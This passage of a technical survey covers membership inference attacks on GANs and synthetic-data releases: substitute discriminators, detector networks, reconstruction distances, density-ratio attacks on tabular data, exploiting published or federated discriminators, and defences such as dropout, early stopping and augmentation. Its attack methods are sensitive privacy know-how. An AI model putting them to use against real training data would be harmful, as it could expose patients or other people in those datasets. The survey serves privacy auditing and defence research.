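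The owner also has to ensure that nothing else in the output reveals the distance to the boundary. Some services return a *counterfactual explanation*, a slightly changed input that would have received a different label. The size of the change estimates the distance, so the attacker learns from one query what HopSkipJump needs thousands to find. Hamdache and colleagues used this and other kinds of explanation to attack classifiers, and reached success rates of up to 95% with one query per candidate.

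## Training a substitute when the discriminator is withheld

Developers usually release neither scores nor labels, because they need the discriminator only during training. They publish the generator or just a batch of its samples. An attacker can train a *substitute discriminator* on the samples, or check the samples directly for signs that a particular record was in the training data.

Either way, the attack depends on what the generator produces. Its samples can expose a training photograph only if training on that photograph made the generator produce similar images more often, which may not happen even when the discriminator has memorised the photograph.

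### LOGAN's black-box attack

Hayes and colleagues proposed the substitute alongside their ranking attack. The attacker proceeds as follows:

1. Collect samples from the target generator.
2. Train a new GAN on them as if they were real data. Its generator learns to imitate the target's samples, and its discriminator learns to tell those samples from the imitations.
3. Apply the top-n rule to the new discriminator's scores.

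The target can be any generative model, since the attacker uses only its output.

The substitute is trained with the target's samples in place of real data, so its ideal output at x is p_target(x) / (p_target(x) + p_local(x)), where p_local is the density of the attacker's own generator. Suppose the target slightly overproduces images close to its training data, with a density of 0.012 at a training photograph and 0.010 at a similar unseen one. If the attacker's generator has a density of 0.010 at both, an ideal substitute would output 0.545 for the member and 0.5 for the non-member. If the attacker's generator matched the target exactly, the output would be 0.5 for both.

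The table gives hit rates for a DCGAN attacking another DCGAN, with the results from the target's own discriminator for comparison:

| Training data | Guessing | Target's discriminator | Substitute, no side knowledge | Substitute, 30% of members and non-members known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 10% | 100% | 40% | 60% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 100% | 37% | 58% |
| Retinal scans | 20% | 95% | 22% | 81% |

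The attacker does not need to know the target's architecture. Against DCGAN+VAE, the same substitute reached 38% on the faces but only 20% on CIFAR-10, where that model's own discriminator had also leaked less.

When the attacker had no side knowledge, the attack worked best after 50,000 training steps with 32 samples per step, for a total of 1.6 million queries. This took about 42 minutes on one graphics card. Hayes and colleagues estimated the cost at $2,352, based on Google's prices for image classification at the time. An attacker who has a copy of the generator can draw the samples for free.

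#### What side knowledge adds

An attacker may already know some of the training photographs, perhaps from a social network or an earlier leak. In the last column of the table, the attacker added known members to the examples labelled "real" and known non-members to those labelled "fake". Adding them from the start gave a weaker discriminator, so Hayes and colleagues waited until step 1,000. Knowing 20% of the members raised the hit rate on the faces to nearly 60% but made no difference on CIFAR-10.

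The gains on faces and CIFAR-10 may be smaller than they look. For a related test, Hayes and colleagues give guessing rates of 12% and 14%, which fit a pool that excludes the known non-members but includes the known members. If the known members counted as hits here too, an attacker could score 37% by listing them and guessing the rest. A hit rate of 60% on the faces would then mean the attacker found 43% of the members it didn't already know, compared with 40% for an attacker with no side knowledge.

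The jump from 22% to 81% on retinal scans is too large for this to explain. Members and non-members again differed in disease grade, so the substitute could have learned from the known examples to recognise a diseased retina. Without those examples, it was trained only on synthetic images of diseased retinas and did little better than guessing.

Non-members are easier to collect than members, since any photograph taken after the model's release will do. Hayes and colleagues therefore also trained a plain classifier to separate the target's samples, labelled "real", from known non-members, labelled "fake". With 20% of the non-members known, it did no better than guessing on either the faces or CIFAR-10, probably because synthetic images differ from photographs in ways unrelated to membership, such as blur or distorted edges. A classifier that relies on these flaws will classify every candidate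 as a non-member, because all candidates are photographs.

### Detector networks

*Black-Box Training Data Identification in GANs via Detector Networks* (Olagoke, Vadhan and Neel, 2023) uses essentially the same design successfully, at least on genetic data. Its *detector* learns to distinguish the target's samples from fresh real examples, and the attacker uses the detector's estimated probability that a candidate came from the generator as a membership score.

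They prove that this attack is optimal under two assumptions. One is that the generator outputs an exact training example with some probability c and otherwise draws a new example from the true distribution:

p_g = (1 − c) · p_data + c · p_train

The other is that the detector is the best possible classifier for its task. Now take any attack with a given FPR and TPR, and apply it to the generator's samples. The share it flags is

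(1 − c) · FPR + c · TPR

With c = 0.1, an attack that catches 20% of members at an FPR of 1% flags 2.9% of generated samples. At a fixed FPR, an attack can flag more generated samples only by catching more members, so the best test for generated samples is also the best test for members. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, that test puts a threshold on p_g(x)/p_data(x), and the ideal detector's output rises with this ratio.

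The genomic GANs that Olagoke and colleagues attacked do not fit the first assumption. The researchers drew at least a million samples and found no exact copy of a training record. Under the assumption, even c = 0.01 would have produced about 10,000 copies. Their detectors also separated synthetic from real genomes with 93% to 99.9% accuracy. A detector that could recognise only copies would have an accuracy of at most (1 + c)/2, so 93% would require at least 86% of the samples to be copies. The detectors must therefore have relied mostly on flaws in the synthetic data. Olagoke and colleagues regard the theorem as an explanation of why the detector does better than guessing, and say the detector is probably far from the best possible attack.

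All of their tabular data is genomic. Each record lists a person's variants at 805 to 10,000 positions in the genome where single letters of DNA differ between people. They trained an ordinary GAN on 3,000 people from the 1000 Genomes project and a Wasserstein GAN on 6,500 people from dbGaP, a US database of genetic studies. The detectors trained on another 2,008 and 5,508 people. An *augmented detector* also received measures of how close each record lies to synthetic and to fresh real records. The table gives the TPR at an FPR of 1%, with a simple distance attack for comparison:

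| Data | Positions | Distance attack | Detector | Augmented detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 Genomes | 805 | 7.8% | 1.9% | 5.3% |
| 1000 Genomes | 5,000 | 1.4% | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| 1000 Genomes | 10,000 | 1.1% | 1.4% | 1.7% |
| dbGaP | 805 | 1.5% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| dbGaP | 5,000 | 1.6% | 3.0% | 6.4% |
| dbGaP | 10,000 | 2.1% | 3.3% | 6.1% |

The plain detector identified at most about three times as many members as guessing would. The augmented detector did better in most rows, perhaps because a few thousand genomes are too few for a network to learn useful distances by itself.

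On images, the results were close to the failure that Hayes and colleagues reported. Olagoke and colleagues trained four kinds of GAN on 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and their detectors on 9,000 others. Against BigGAN, DCGAN and a GAN with a projection discriminator, the detectors caught between 0.8% and 2.2% of members at a false positive rate of 1%. One version, which caught 1.2% to 2.0%, compared the target's samples with those of a variational autoencoder trained on the fresh images, so the detector could not rely simply on telling photographs from synthetic images. Olagoke and colleagues describe true positive rates on images as two to six times those of guessing, but the largest ratio comes from a false positive rate of 0.1%. Because the test had only about 1,000 non-members, that ratio rests on roughly six members caught and one non-member wrongly flagged.

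### Measuring how closely the generator can reproduce a candidate

A substitute is not the only option. Chen and colleagues assume that an image is more likely to be a member if the generator is more likely to produce it, and they estimate that likelihood from distances. With k samples from the generator, the estimate is

(1/k) Σ exp(−L(x, sampleᵢ))

where L measures how different two images are. The nearest sample usually dominates this sum. If three samples lie at distances 2, 6 and 7, the nearest contributes about 98% of the total. The attack therefore keeps only the distance to the nearest sample and calls x a member if it is below a threshold. Hayes and colleagues had tried averaging the distance over many samples and did no better than guessing. An average depends mostly on samples that look nothing like the candidate, which may be why it failed.

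An attacker who controls the noise input or has access to the weights searches for the closest match instead of relying on random samples. For images, Chen and colleagues measure closeness by combining the pixel difference with the difference in a pretrained network's features. They also penalise noise vectors unlike those the generator normally receives.

Like discriminator scores, these distances depend partly on how easy an image is. To correct for this, Chen and colleagues train a reference GAN on separate data and subtract its reconstruction error:

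L_cal(x) = L(x, best match from target) − L(x, best match from reference)

The calibrated error is the target's reconstruction error minus the reference model's. If the target reproduces one portrait with an error of 0.20 and the reference with 0.21, the calibrated error is −0.01. A more complicated portrait with errors of 0.50 and 0.65 gets −0.15, which makes it the stronger candidate for membership in the training set although its raw error is higher. Calibration needs one reference model, whereas LiRA needs hundreds, but it does not estimate how much the error would vary between training runs. It raised the attack's AUC on PGGAN from 0.59 to 0.68 when the attacker had the generator's weights, but when the attacker had only generated samples, it added at most 0.01 on any of the four GANs trained on faces.

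#### What each level of access is worth

Chen and colleagues compared all the levels of access on GANs trained on 20,000 CelebA photographs. The table gives AUCs:

| Attacker has | PGGAN | Wasserstein GAN | DCGAN | VAEGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samples, with a LOGAN substitute | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Samples, with nearest-sample distance | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Control of the noise | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
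| Generator's weights | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| Discriminator | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.61 |

For three of the four models, an attacker can learn far more from the discriminator than from the generator. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the discriminator's training, which explicitly pushes members' scores away from those of synthetic images.

The exception is VAEGAN, which combines a GAN with a variational autoencoder. Its generator is also the decoder that rebuilds training images from compressed codes, so unlike an ordinary GAN's generator, it is trained directly on real examples and learns to reproduce each of them. The same attack on a plain variational autoencoder reached an AUC of 0.94. Withholding the discriminator would do little to protect a VAEGAN if the developer published the generator's weights. Part of the difference between 0.76 and 0.61 may come from the methods,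 though, because Chen and colleagues calibrated the attack on the generator but not the one on the discriminator.

The substitute's AUCs of 0.50 to 0.57 look much worse than its hit rate of 40% in the original study. Training set size probably explains most of the difference. Against PGGAN, the uncalibrated nearest-sample attack had an AUC of 0.95 with 1,024 training photographs, 0.79 with 2,048, 0.58 with 4,096 and 0.51 with 20,000. The face model in the original study had trained on only 1,323. More samples did not make up for a large training set, since the substitute's AUC against PGGAN rose only from 0.51 with 64 samples to 0.58 with 60,000, then stopped improving.

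The intensive-care records show the effect of training set size most clearly. These are AUCs for attacks on a Wasserstein GAN:

| Patients in training set | LOGAN substitute | Nearest-sample distance | Generator's weights | Discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 1,024 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| 2,048 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| 4,096 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
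| 8,192 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.98 |

Withholding the discriminator protects almost no one when the training set has 64 patients, because an attacker can identify the members from the generated samples alone. With 8,192 patients, withholding it reduces a nearly perfect attack to one slightly better than guessing.

### What auditors measure in released samples

Recent work concentrates on tables of synthetic records, such as patient or bank data, that an organisation releases without the model. The attacker has only these records and usually a *reference set* of real records from the same population. Ward, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Ensembling Membership Inference Attacks Against Tabular Generative Models*, compared eight attacks for this setting. They replace the discriminator's score with one of the following signals:

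| Attack | What it measures for a candidate x |
|---|---|
| DCR | Distance to the nearest synthetic record |
| DCR-Diff | That distance minus the distance to the nearest reference record |
| Monte Carlo | Share of synthetic records within a set distance of x |
| DOMIAS | Density of synthetic records at x, divided by density of reference records |
| DPI | Ratio of synthetic to reference records among x's nearest neighbours |
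| LOGAN variant | Output of a GAN's discriminator that separates synthetic from reference records |
| Classifier | The same, with an ordinary classifier such as a random forest |
| Gen-LRA | How much adding x to the reference set helps explain nearby synthetic records |

The attack called "LOGAN" in these benchmarks compares the target's samples with real reference records, much like the classifier with which Hayes and colleagues did no better than guessing. It is a different attack from the one that found 40% of the faces, so its low scores in recent papers are weak evidence about the original method.

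DOMIAS treats a high ratio of synthetic to real density as a sign of membership. If the density at a patient's record is 0.03 among synthetic records and 0.01 among reference records, the patient's score is 3. An ideal discriminator would give that record a low score, because its output rises with the ratio of real to synthetic density. Both attacks can still identify members correctly, because a trained discriminator scores members highly when it has memorised them, while DOMIAS detects places where the generator produces too many records.

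Ward, Wang and Cheng (2025), in *Privacy Auditing Synthetic Data Release through Local Likelihood Attacks*, argue that DOMIAS tests the wrong thing. A generator may overproduce records in some region for reasons unrelated to the candidate. Their own attack, Gen-LRA, estimates the density of the reference set, adds the candidate to that set and estimates the density again. It then sums the change in log density over the ten synthetic records nearest to the candidate. For a reference set of m records, the result is approximately

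(1/(m + 1)) Σ [K(s − x)/p_R(s) − 1]

where s runs over those ten records, p_R is the estimated reference density and K is a bell curve centred on the candidate. Suppose m is 999. A synthetic record where K is 5 and the reference density is 0.1 adds (50 − 1)/1,000, about 0.05, while one too far away for K to matter subtracts 0.001. The score is therefore high when several synthetic records cluster around the candidate in a region where real records are rare.

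Ward and colleagues tested this in a simulation, drawing half of the synthetic records from the true distribution and making the other half by adding noise to training records. With little noise, DOMIAS, the distance attack and Gen-LRA had similar AUCs of about 0.69. With moderate noise, no single synthetic record was a reliable copy, and only Gen-LRA with ten neighbours remained effective. With heavy noise, every attack did no better than guessing. The simulation uses the same model of overfitting as their theory, so it cannot show how often real generators behave this way.

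Their benchmark covers 1,525 synthetic datasets from nine kinds of generator. Gen-LRA had the highest AUC on 38.6% of them, more than twice the share of any other attack. Even so, its 100 highest AUCs averaged only 0.59, and its 100 highest TPRs at an FPR of 1% averaged 5.3%. Of the 100 datasets with the most leakage by AUC, 42 came from RealTabFormer, a language-model-based generator that often produces near-copies of training records.

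The ensembling study, which shares three of its four authors with the Gen-LRA paper, found a different ranking. Across 2,565 combinations of generator, dataset and random seed, Gen-LRA had the fifth-best average rank of the eight attacks. DPI had the best average rank, but it had the highest AUC in just 16.2% of cases. The two benchmarks used different datasets and partly different generators, so an attack's rank seems to depend heavily on what it is tested against. On one set of synthetic credit records, many pairs of attacks disagreed on 20% to 40% of the people.

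An attacker who can't tell which method will work best can combine them. Ward and colleagues combined eight attacks by averaging their scores or by voting, and a randomly chosen combination had a higher AUC than a randomly chosen single attack on 90.6% of the synthetic datasets. An auditor who runs only one attack and finds nothing may have missed something that another attack would detect.

All of these attacks except DCR and Monte Carlo need a reference set, and one from a different population could distort their results. If a hospital's patients are older than those in the reference set, synthetic records of older people will look overproduced whether or not the generator has overfitted. In *When Privacy Isn't Synthetic*, Mustaquim, Kotal and Yi (2025) propose an attack that needs no reference set. It groups the synthetic records into clusters and takes the most central record of each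 as a likely neighbour of real training records. They measure success by the share of these central records that lie within a chosen distance of a training record. But a generator that had learned only the population's general distribution would also produce clusters where real people are common, close to members and non-members alike. Showing that the attack reveals membership would require the central records to lie closer to training records than to an equal number of unseen ones.

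## When an attacker can reach a discriminator

Outsiders can sometimes get hold of a discriminator, despite the common objection that developers usually discard it after training. Some developers publish it, others leave copies in their training files, and in joint training every participant may receive it.

### Published files

The objection holds for BigGAN. Brock and colleagues found severe memorisation in its discriminator, but outsiders cannot query the discriminator because DeepMind has not released its weights. The GitHub repository *pytorch pretrained BigGAN*, a conversion of the models that DeepMind did release, contains only the generator.

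Other releases are less careful and include the discriminator. Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, scans uploaded files and lists the program components they need. For R3GAN, a recent GAN design, the list includes several discriminator components, so the file almost certainly contains the discriminator. NVIDIA's StyleGAN3 files also contain one, which Grissom and colleagues used to score the FFHQ portraits. For another model, uploaded by a private user, the scan lists discriminator components and parts of EfficientNet, a vision network usually pretrained on other photographs. That discriminator may leak less, since Kumari and colleagues found that discriminators built on pretrained features did better on unseen images.

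Developers publish discriminators mainly to allow fine-tuning. To adapt a GAN to new images, people continue its training from a saved file, which works best with both the generator and the discriminator. NVIDIA's researchers trained StyleGAN3 on faces from paintings this way, starting from a version trained on FFHQ. People who only want to generate images don't need the discriminator, and removing it takes a few lines of code. One script on Hugging Face deletes everything except the averaged generator from a set of StyleGAN files before republishing them.

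These examples expose little, because the best-known GANs were trained on public photographs. The risk is greater if a hospital fine-tunes a public model on a few hundred of its own scans and then publishes the complete file, as StyleGAN's developers do with their models. Anyone could then download a discriminator that has probably memorised those scans.

### Leaked files, insiders and auditors

Deleting the discriminator from the published file may not keep it from an attacker. According to NVIDIA's instructions, StyleGAN3's training program saves the networks at regular intervals, so a long run can leave dozens of copies in a training folder or a backup.

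A series of copies saved during training is also more useful to an attacker than the final copy alone. Early in training, members and unseen images tend to score alike, so an early score roughly indicates how easily the discriminator accepts an image as real. Suppose one photograph's score rises from 2.5 in an early copy to 3.0 in the last, and another's rises from 0.5 to 2.8. The second is the better candidate for membership because its score rose more, even though its final score is lower. Comparing copies this way could be an alternative to shadow models that takes less computation. The attacker would still have to allow for images whose scores rise because the generator has changed.

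An employee who can open the training folder can often open the training data too, and then doesn't need the attack. The attack matters more when a contractor manages the servers without permission to see patient records, or when a company deletes the data but keeps the model files. In the second case, the discriminator could reveal whose records the company had used.

Auditors who suspect a company of misusing records have a legitimate reason to ask for access to the discriminator. A developer who destroys it protects the people in the training set from attackers but also removes some of the best evidence an auditor could use.

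### Discriminators in current systems

Diffusion models have replaced GANs in much of image generation, but developers still train discriminators as parts of other systems. An *audio codec* compresses sound into a short code and rebuilds it. Chow and colleagues note that the codecs SoundStream and EnCodec use an adversarial loss, and that such codecs are essential to music generators such as MusicLM and MusicGen. *Image tokenisers* do a similar job for images, and many use a discriminator to make the rebuilt image sharper. Developers also use discriminators to turn slow diffusion models into generators that need only one or a few steps.

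None of these systems needs its discriminator after training. The public can download the discriminator if the developer released a full training checkpoint, but not if the developer released a stripped model, so an attacker or auditor has to inspect each file.

There is little evidence on how much these discriminators leak. In December 2025, Chow and colleagues knew of only one earlier membership inference study on generative audio, an attack on text-to-speech diffusion models, and described theirs as the first on audio from GANs. Their near-chance result on MuseGAN's piano rolls is weak evidence about codecs, because codecs process recorded sound.

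A codec's discriminator also has a different task, which is to distinguish recordings from their rebuilt versions. It can do this well by recognising the flaws that compression leaves, which may reduce memorisation, at least when the training collection is large. Memorisation seems more likely in fast diffusion models, since one such system in 2025 required a gradient penalty to keep its discriminator from overfitting.

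### Training shared among several parties

Joint training gives an attacker access without any leak. Ghavamipour, Turkmen and colleagues explain that organisations reluctant to share sensitive data can train a GAN together in a *federated* way, in which the data stays where it is. In a typical design, each round has three steps:

1. A central server sends the current generator and discriminator to every participant.
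2. Each participant trains both networks on its own data and returns the new weights.
3. The server averages the returned weights, giving more influence to participants with more data.

If three hospitals train a GAN this way, each receives a discriminator trained on data from the other two hospitals' patients. Any of the hospitals can use it to score a candidate scan, and can do so every round.

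In another design, AsyncGAN, each participant keeps its own discriminator and the server holds the generator. The server sends synthetic images and receives gradients that show how to change each image to raise its score. This hides the discriminators' weights from the server, but a dishonest server could send a real patient's scan in place of a synthetic image and study the gradient that comes back.

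Participants can also learn from how the shared model changes. If a weight moves from 0.50 to 0.47 in one round and a participant knows that its own update contributed −0.01, the others together contributed −0.02. With only two participants, each can recover the other's complete update. In *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning*, Melis, Song and colleagues (2018) used shared updates to determine whether particular location histories had helped train a gender classifier. They identified every history that had been used in training, and 99% of the histories they flagged had been used. They attacked classifiers rather than GANs, but a discriminator's updates also come from its owner's private examples.

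### Generating another participant's class

The best-known attack on joint training makes a discriminator out of a network that was never meant to be one. Hitaj, Ateniese and Perez-Cruz (2017), in *Deep Models Under the GAN*, consider participants who train a shared classifier. The victim has images of classes a and b, while the attacker has images of class b and wants to know what class a looks like. The attacker also declares an extra class, c, and repeats these steps:

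1. Download the current shared classifier and use a copy of it as the discriminator of a local GAN.
2. Train a local generator to produce images that the copy assigns to class a.
3. Label the generated images as class c and add them to the local training data.
4. Train the local classifier on this data and upload the update.

The victim trains the classifier on real images of class a, which the attacker never sees. The attacker then uses the classifier's gradients to train a generator, just as a GAN uses the discriminator's gradients.

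The false label in step 3 makes the attack stronger. Once the classifier has learned to put the attacker's imitations in class c, the victim's next updates have to separate the real images of class a from those imitations. This forces the classifier to learn finer details of class a, which the attacker's generator can then use. *Key Protected Classification for Collaborative Learning* attributes the attack's power to this influence over the other participants' training, and Hitaj and colleagues found that the generated digits were visibly clearer with it than in a passive version of the attack.

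In their main test on MNIST, the victim had the digits 0 to 4 and the attacker had 5 to 9. The attacker produced recognisable versions of the victim's digits even when the participants exchanged only 10% of the model's parameters. They also used a set of 400 photographs of 40 people, ten of each. In one experiment, 40 honest participants each held the photographs of one person. The attacker had no data but still generated a recognisable likeness of a targeted person.

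Hitaj and colleagues added noise to the shared updates, but this did not stop the attack at privacy budgets of 10 and 100 per parameter. These budgets are very large and give little protection. At a budget of 0.01, both the attack and the classifier failed.

#### Why the results are not training records

The attacker's generator learns only which changes make an image look more like class a to the classifier. Many different images can look like class a, and nothing directs the generator towards any particular training image. Hitaj and colleagues say that their generated face was not in the training set. When they targeted the horse class in CIFAR-10, which has about 6,000 images, the results suggested that the class contained animals, probably horses, but did not reproduce any particular photograph.

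Melis and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on *LOGAN*, argue that the generated images look like training data only when everything in a class looks alike. Any convincing 9 resembles the 9s in the training set, and any good likeness of a person resembles that person's photographs. When they ran a GAN attack on a gender classifier, it produced generic female faces that did not reveal which women were in the training set. They saw no evidence that the method could distinguish a training image from others of the same class. *An Overview of Privacy in Machine Learning* (2020) repeats this criticism.

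They also object that one participant must own all the data for the targeted class, and say they know of no real deployment where one does. If several hospitals had images of the same disease, the attacker would learn what the disease looks like across all of them.

This is not membership inference, as the critics rightly say, but a generated likeness can still violate privacy when a class consists of one person. For example, it could reveal the face of someone whose identity was supposed to stay secret. Hitaj and colleagues point out that protecting single records does not prevent this. Removing one of a person's ten photographs barely changes what the classifier learns about their face, so a privacy guarantee would have to cover all ten together.

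### Computing the discriminator in secret

Shared gradients can reveal actual training images, unlike the attack by Hitaj and colleagues. Suppose a discriminator trains on one image x, and its first layer multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds a constant called a bias. In one update, the changes to a unit's weights and bias are

Δw = −αgx and Δb = −αg

where α is the learning rate and g is the unit's error signal. Dividing Δw by Δb gives x. If the bias changes by −0.02 and the weights for two pixels change by −0.010 and −0.016, the pixels had values of 0.5 and 0.8. A batch of several images mixes their contributions, which makes the reconstruction harder.

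In *Achieving Data Reconstruction Hardness and Efficient Computation in Multiparty Minimax Training*, Nguyen, Ren and colleagues (2025) propose to prevent this with *multiparty computation*, a form of cryptography in which several servers compute a result without seeing the inputs. Each data owner splits every pixel into two random-looking numbers that add up to the true value. For example, a pixel of 200 could become 5,317 for one server and −5,117 for the other. The servers can add these numbers without communicating, but they must exchange messages to multiply or compare them, which makes training slow. The scheme assumes that the servers follow the rules and do not pool their numbers.

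The baseline keeps both networks secret. The two new protocols make the generator public during training, since it takes only noise as input:

- *Protocol 1* keeps the whole discriminator secret. The servers reveal only the gradients that the generator needs, which show how to change each synthetic image to raise its score.
- *Protocol 2* keeps only the discriminator's first layers secret. The servers reveal the output of these layers for both real and synthetic images, and run the remaining layers in the open.

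The table gives the time for 50,000 training steps on one desktop computer, and the FID (lower is better):

| Training method | MNIST | CelebA | FID on CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, nothing secret | 7 minutes | 20 minutes | 49 |
| Both networks secret | 28 hours | 66 hours | Training failed |
| Protocol 1 | 19 hours | 33 hours | 95 |
| Protocol 2, three secret layers | 8 hours | 16 hours | 91 |
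| Protocol 2, two secret layers | 6 hours | 12 hours | 99 |
| Protocol 2, one secret layer | 3 hours | 4 hours | 79 |

Nguyen and colleagues report savings of up to 16 times over full secrecy with one secret layer, but their security argument for Protocol 2 requires three. With three, the saving on CelebA is about four times, and training still takes 49 times as long as usual.

They also tried to reconstruct images from what each method reveals, and measured similarity to the originals on a scale where 1 means identical. On CelebA, similarity was 0.79 for ordinary federated training, 0.36 with one secret layer and about 0.20 with two or three. Two secret layers were therefore enough in practice against this attack, although a better attack might need fewer queries.

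#### What the proofs leave open

For the public generator, the proof considers a discriminator with two linear layers. It shows that many different images could have produced the same public update, and limits the attacker's chance of success to δ if the learning rate satisfies

α ≤ 4δ^(1/d) / ((1 + √2)ε)

where d is the number of values in an image and ε is how close a reconstruction must be to count as a success. Because d is large, δ can be tiny without making the limit on α much stricter. But the calculation treats all images within a large region as equally likely. A real attacker knows that the answer is, say, a face, which rules out nearly all of them.

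The argument for Protocol 2 relies on a result that, if a particular cryptographic problem is hard, no efficient method can learn every three-layer network of a certain type from its outputs. Some of these networks may still be easy to learn, and a trained discriminator could be one of them.

Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that neither protocol guarantees protection against membership inference. In the example from their proof, the logit of a two-layer linear discriminator is w·x for a single list of weights w, and the gradients that the servers reveal are multiples of w. Either server could therefore work out w up to a scale factor, rank any set of candidates by w·x, and run the top-n attack on them without being able to reconstruct a single image. A deep discriminator would reveal less, because each gradient describes the score only near one synthetic image.

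### Is membership inference a practical threat?

*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, from March 2026, argues that the danger is exaggerated. It sets five conditions for a real threat:

- The training data must allow an attacker to learn something sensitive with certainty.
- The target must not overfit, which the review defines as a gap of at most 10 percentage points between training and test accuracy.
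- The target's accuracy must be within 5% of the best available model's.
- At least 95% of the people the attack flags must be members when one candidate in ten is a member, with a false positive rate near zero.
- The attack must be affordable, which excludes those that train many extra models.

None of the 13 attacks on classifiers that the review covers met all five criteria. Of 61 combinations of attack and dataset, only 16 were reliable enough. Among the 37 with enough information to judge overfitting, only seven used a model that was both competitive and not overfitted.

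*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* leaves generative models to future work, and its second condition is hard to apply to discriminators. Companies have a reason not to release an overfitted classifier, because it is a bad product, but users judge a GAN by its generator. BigGAN's generator was the best of its kind even though its discriminator had a gap of over 40 points. The ranking attack also easily meets the paper's condition on cost.

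The first condition is more controversial. The review argues that an attacker can be certain of a person's private attributes only if the training data covers an entire population, in which case everyone already knows who the members are. Otherwise, the person can claim that the record belongs to someone similar. That claim is plausible for a record containing only age, sex and postcode, but much less so for a photograph or a scan. The review also accepts that membership alone can be sensitive, for example in data from an addiction treatment programme.

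Pilgram, Dankar and colleagues (2025), in *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data*, take membership disclosure more seriously. Over three rounds, they asked a panel of 13 privacy experts to rate recommendations for testing synthetic tables. The panel agreed that membership disclosure is important and that evaluators should compare an attack's success with guessing. It was uncertain about a proposed threshold of 0.2 for the improvement over guessing, measured with a score that combines precision and the TPR. Josep Domingo-Ferrer co-wrote both papers, which are partly compatible. Evaluators can follow this paper's recommendation to measure membership disclosure carefully and still heed the other's warning against treating every successful test as a serious threat.

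The panel also agreed that a test should reflect what the attacker would learn. Pilgram and colleagues give the example of synthetic data based on 1,000 young people with HIV in Ottawa. If the candidates are the city's 2,172 young people with HIV, 46% are members, but the attacker already knows they have HIV. If the candidates are all 322,835 young people in the city, membership would reveal the diagnosis, but only 0.3% are members.

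An attack on a discriminator could succeed even in the harder case if the network had thoroughly memorised its data. Hayes and colleagues' perfect result on faces suggests a false positive rate below about 1 in 4,000. At that rate, an attacker would flag all 1,000 members and at most about 80 other people, so at least 93% of those flagged would have HIV. For an ordinary GAN on MNIST, Sebag and colleagues found that the attack flagged 88% of members and 39% of non-members. At those rates, the attacker would flag 880 members and about 125,500 others, so fewer than 1% of those flagged would be members.

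## Defences that narrow the train-test gap

A developer can change a GAN's training so that the discriminator no longer scores training examples higher than unseen real ones. Hiding the discriminator's outputs or withholding the network does not remove what it has memorised. Some changes to training constrain the discriminator directly. Others change only the generator's task, and protect the discriminator only if its scores change as a result.

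### Dropout and weight normalisation

Hayes and colleagues tried two standard techniques on GANs trained on Labeled Faces in the Wild. They used dropout with probability 0.5 in every layer of the discriminator. *Weight normalisation* stores each unit's weights as a length and a direction, so that training can adjust the two separately. They applied it to every layer of both networks. The table shows how far the ranking attack improved on guessing:

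| Training set | No defence | Weight normalisation | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten most photographed people | 89% | 88% | 70% |
| 500 most photographed people | 52% | 46% | 23% |

These figures appear to be the hit rate minus the rate expected from guessing. The attack on unprotected discriminators was nearly perfect whatever the size of the training set, so a 52-point improvement implies that guessing is right about 48% of the time. With dropout, the attack's hit rate would then still have been about 71% on the 500 people and 81% on the ten.

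Dropout also slowed training considerably, so the GAN needed more epochs to produce plausible faces. Hit rates rise with training, so if Hayes and colleagues compared models after the same number of epochs, part of dropout's benefit may come from a discriminator that had learned less. Weight normalisation often made training unstable, with one network overpowering the other. Shateri and colleagues add that finding the right dropout rate and layers often takes trial and error.

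### Stopping before the attack works

A developer can also run the attack on their own model. They know which examples are members and can hold back some real examples as non-members, so they can measure the hit rate of every saved copy. Hayes and colleagues suggest stopping training when the images look good but the hit rate is still low. They did not test this, and judging by their results, some datasets may have no such point. On the ten most photographed people, the hit rate had reached 80% by epoch 100, while the images were still improving.

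The MNIST run that Shateri and colleagues tracked is more encouraging. Stopping training around the hundredth pass, before the discriminator's scores for training and test digits separated, would have left little difference for a ranking attack to exploit.

Early stopping is less practical with small datasets. Ha, Hwang and colleagues (2022), in *Membership Privacy-preserving GAN*, trained several GANs on only 220 MNIST digits and measured how useful the synthetic digits were for training a classifier. Between epochs 40 and 80, an attack using the discriminator's score was right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At that stage, classifiers trained on the synthetic digits recognised fewer than 40% of real ones, except when the GAN used the defence the paper proposes. Stopping early enough to protect the members would have made the synthetic data in this experiment nearly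 useless.

### Augmentation

*Adaptive discriminator augmentation*, which Karras and colleagues developed for small datasets, makes exact memorisation harder by distorting the images. It uses 18 transformations, including flips, rotations, shifts and colour changes, and applies each with probability p to every image the discriminator receives, real or synthetic. With p = 0.2, fewer than 2% of images would pass through all 18 unaltered.

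The generator may learn to produce distorted images itself, but only if the distortions remove too much information about the original distribution. For example, if the program rotates every portrait by a random multiple of 90 degrees, the generator cannot learn which way up faces should be. If the program skips the rotation part of the time, upright faces remain the most common, and the generator can match the distorted data only by drawing faces upright. In practice, distortions were safe when applied with a probability p below about 0.8.

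The program starts with p at zero and adjusts it every four batches. It raises p when r_t, which measures overfitting from the sign of the training images' logits, exceeds 0.6. This improved the best FID on CIFAR-10 from 5.59 to 2.42, and a few thousand images often gave results that had previously required ten times as many. Stronger distortions slowed training, and on the largest dataset they made the generated images worse.

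These results all concern image quality. No known study measures the method's effect on membership inference, and the indirect evidence is mixed. Karras and colleagues found that the discriminator's scores for real and generated images kept overlapping, which should shrink the train-test gap. But Kumari and colleagues found that StyleGAN2's discriminator still did poorly on unseen portraits when it trained on 1,000 images with these distortions. Other researchers searched five published GANs for copied CIFAR-10 images and found the most, 150, from the one trained with adaptive augmentation. That GAN also made the best images, so augmentation may not be the cause, but it did not prevent copying.

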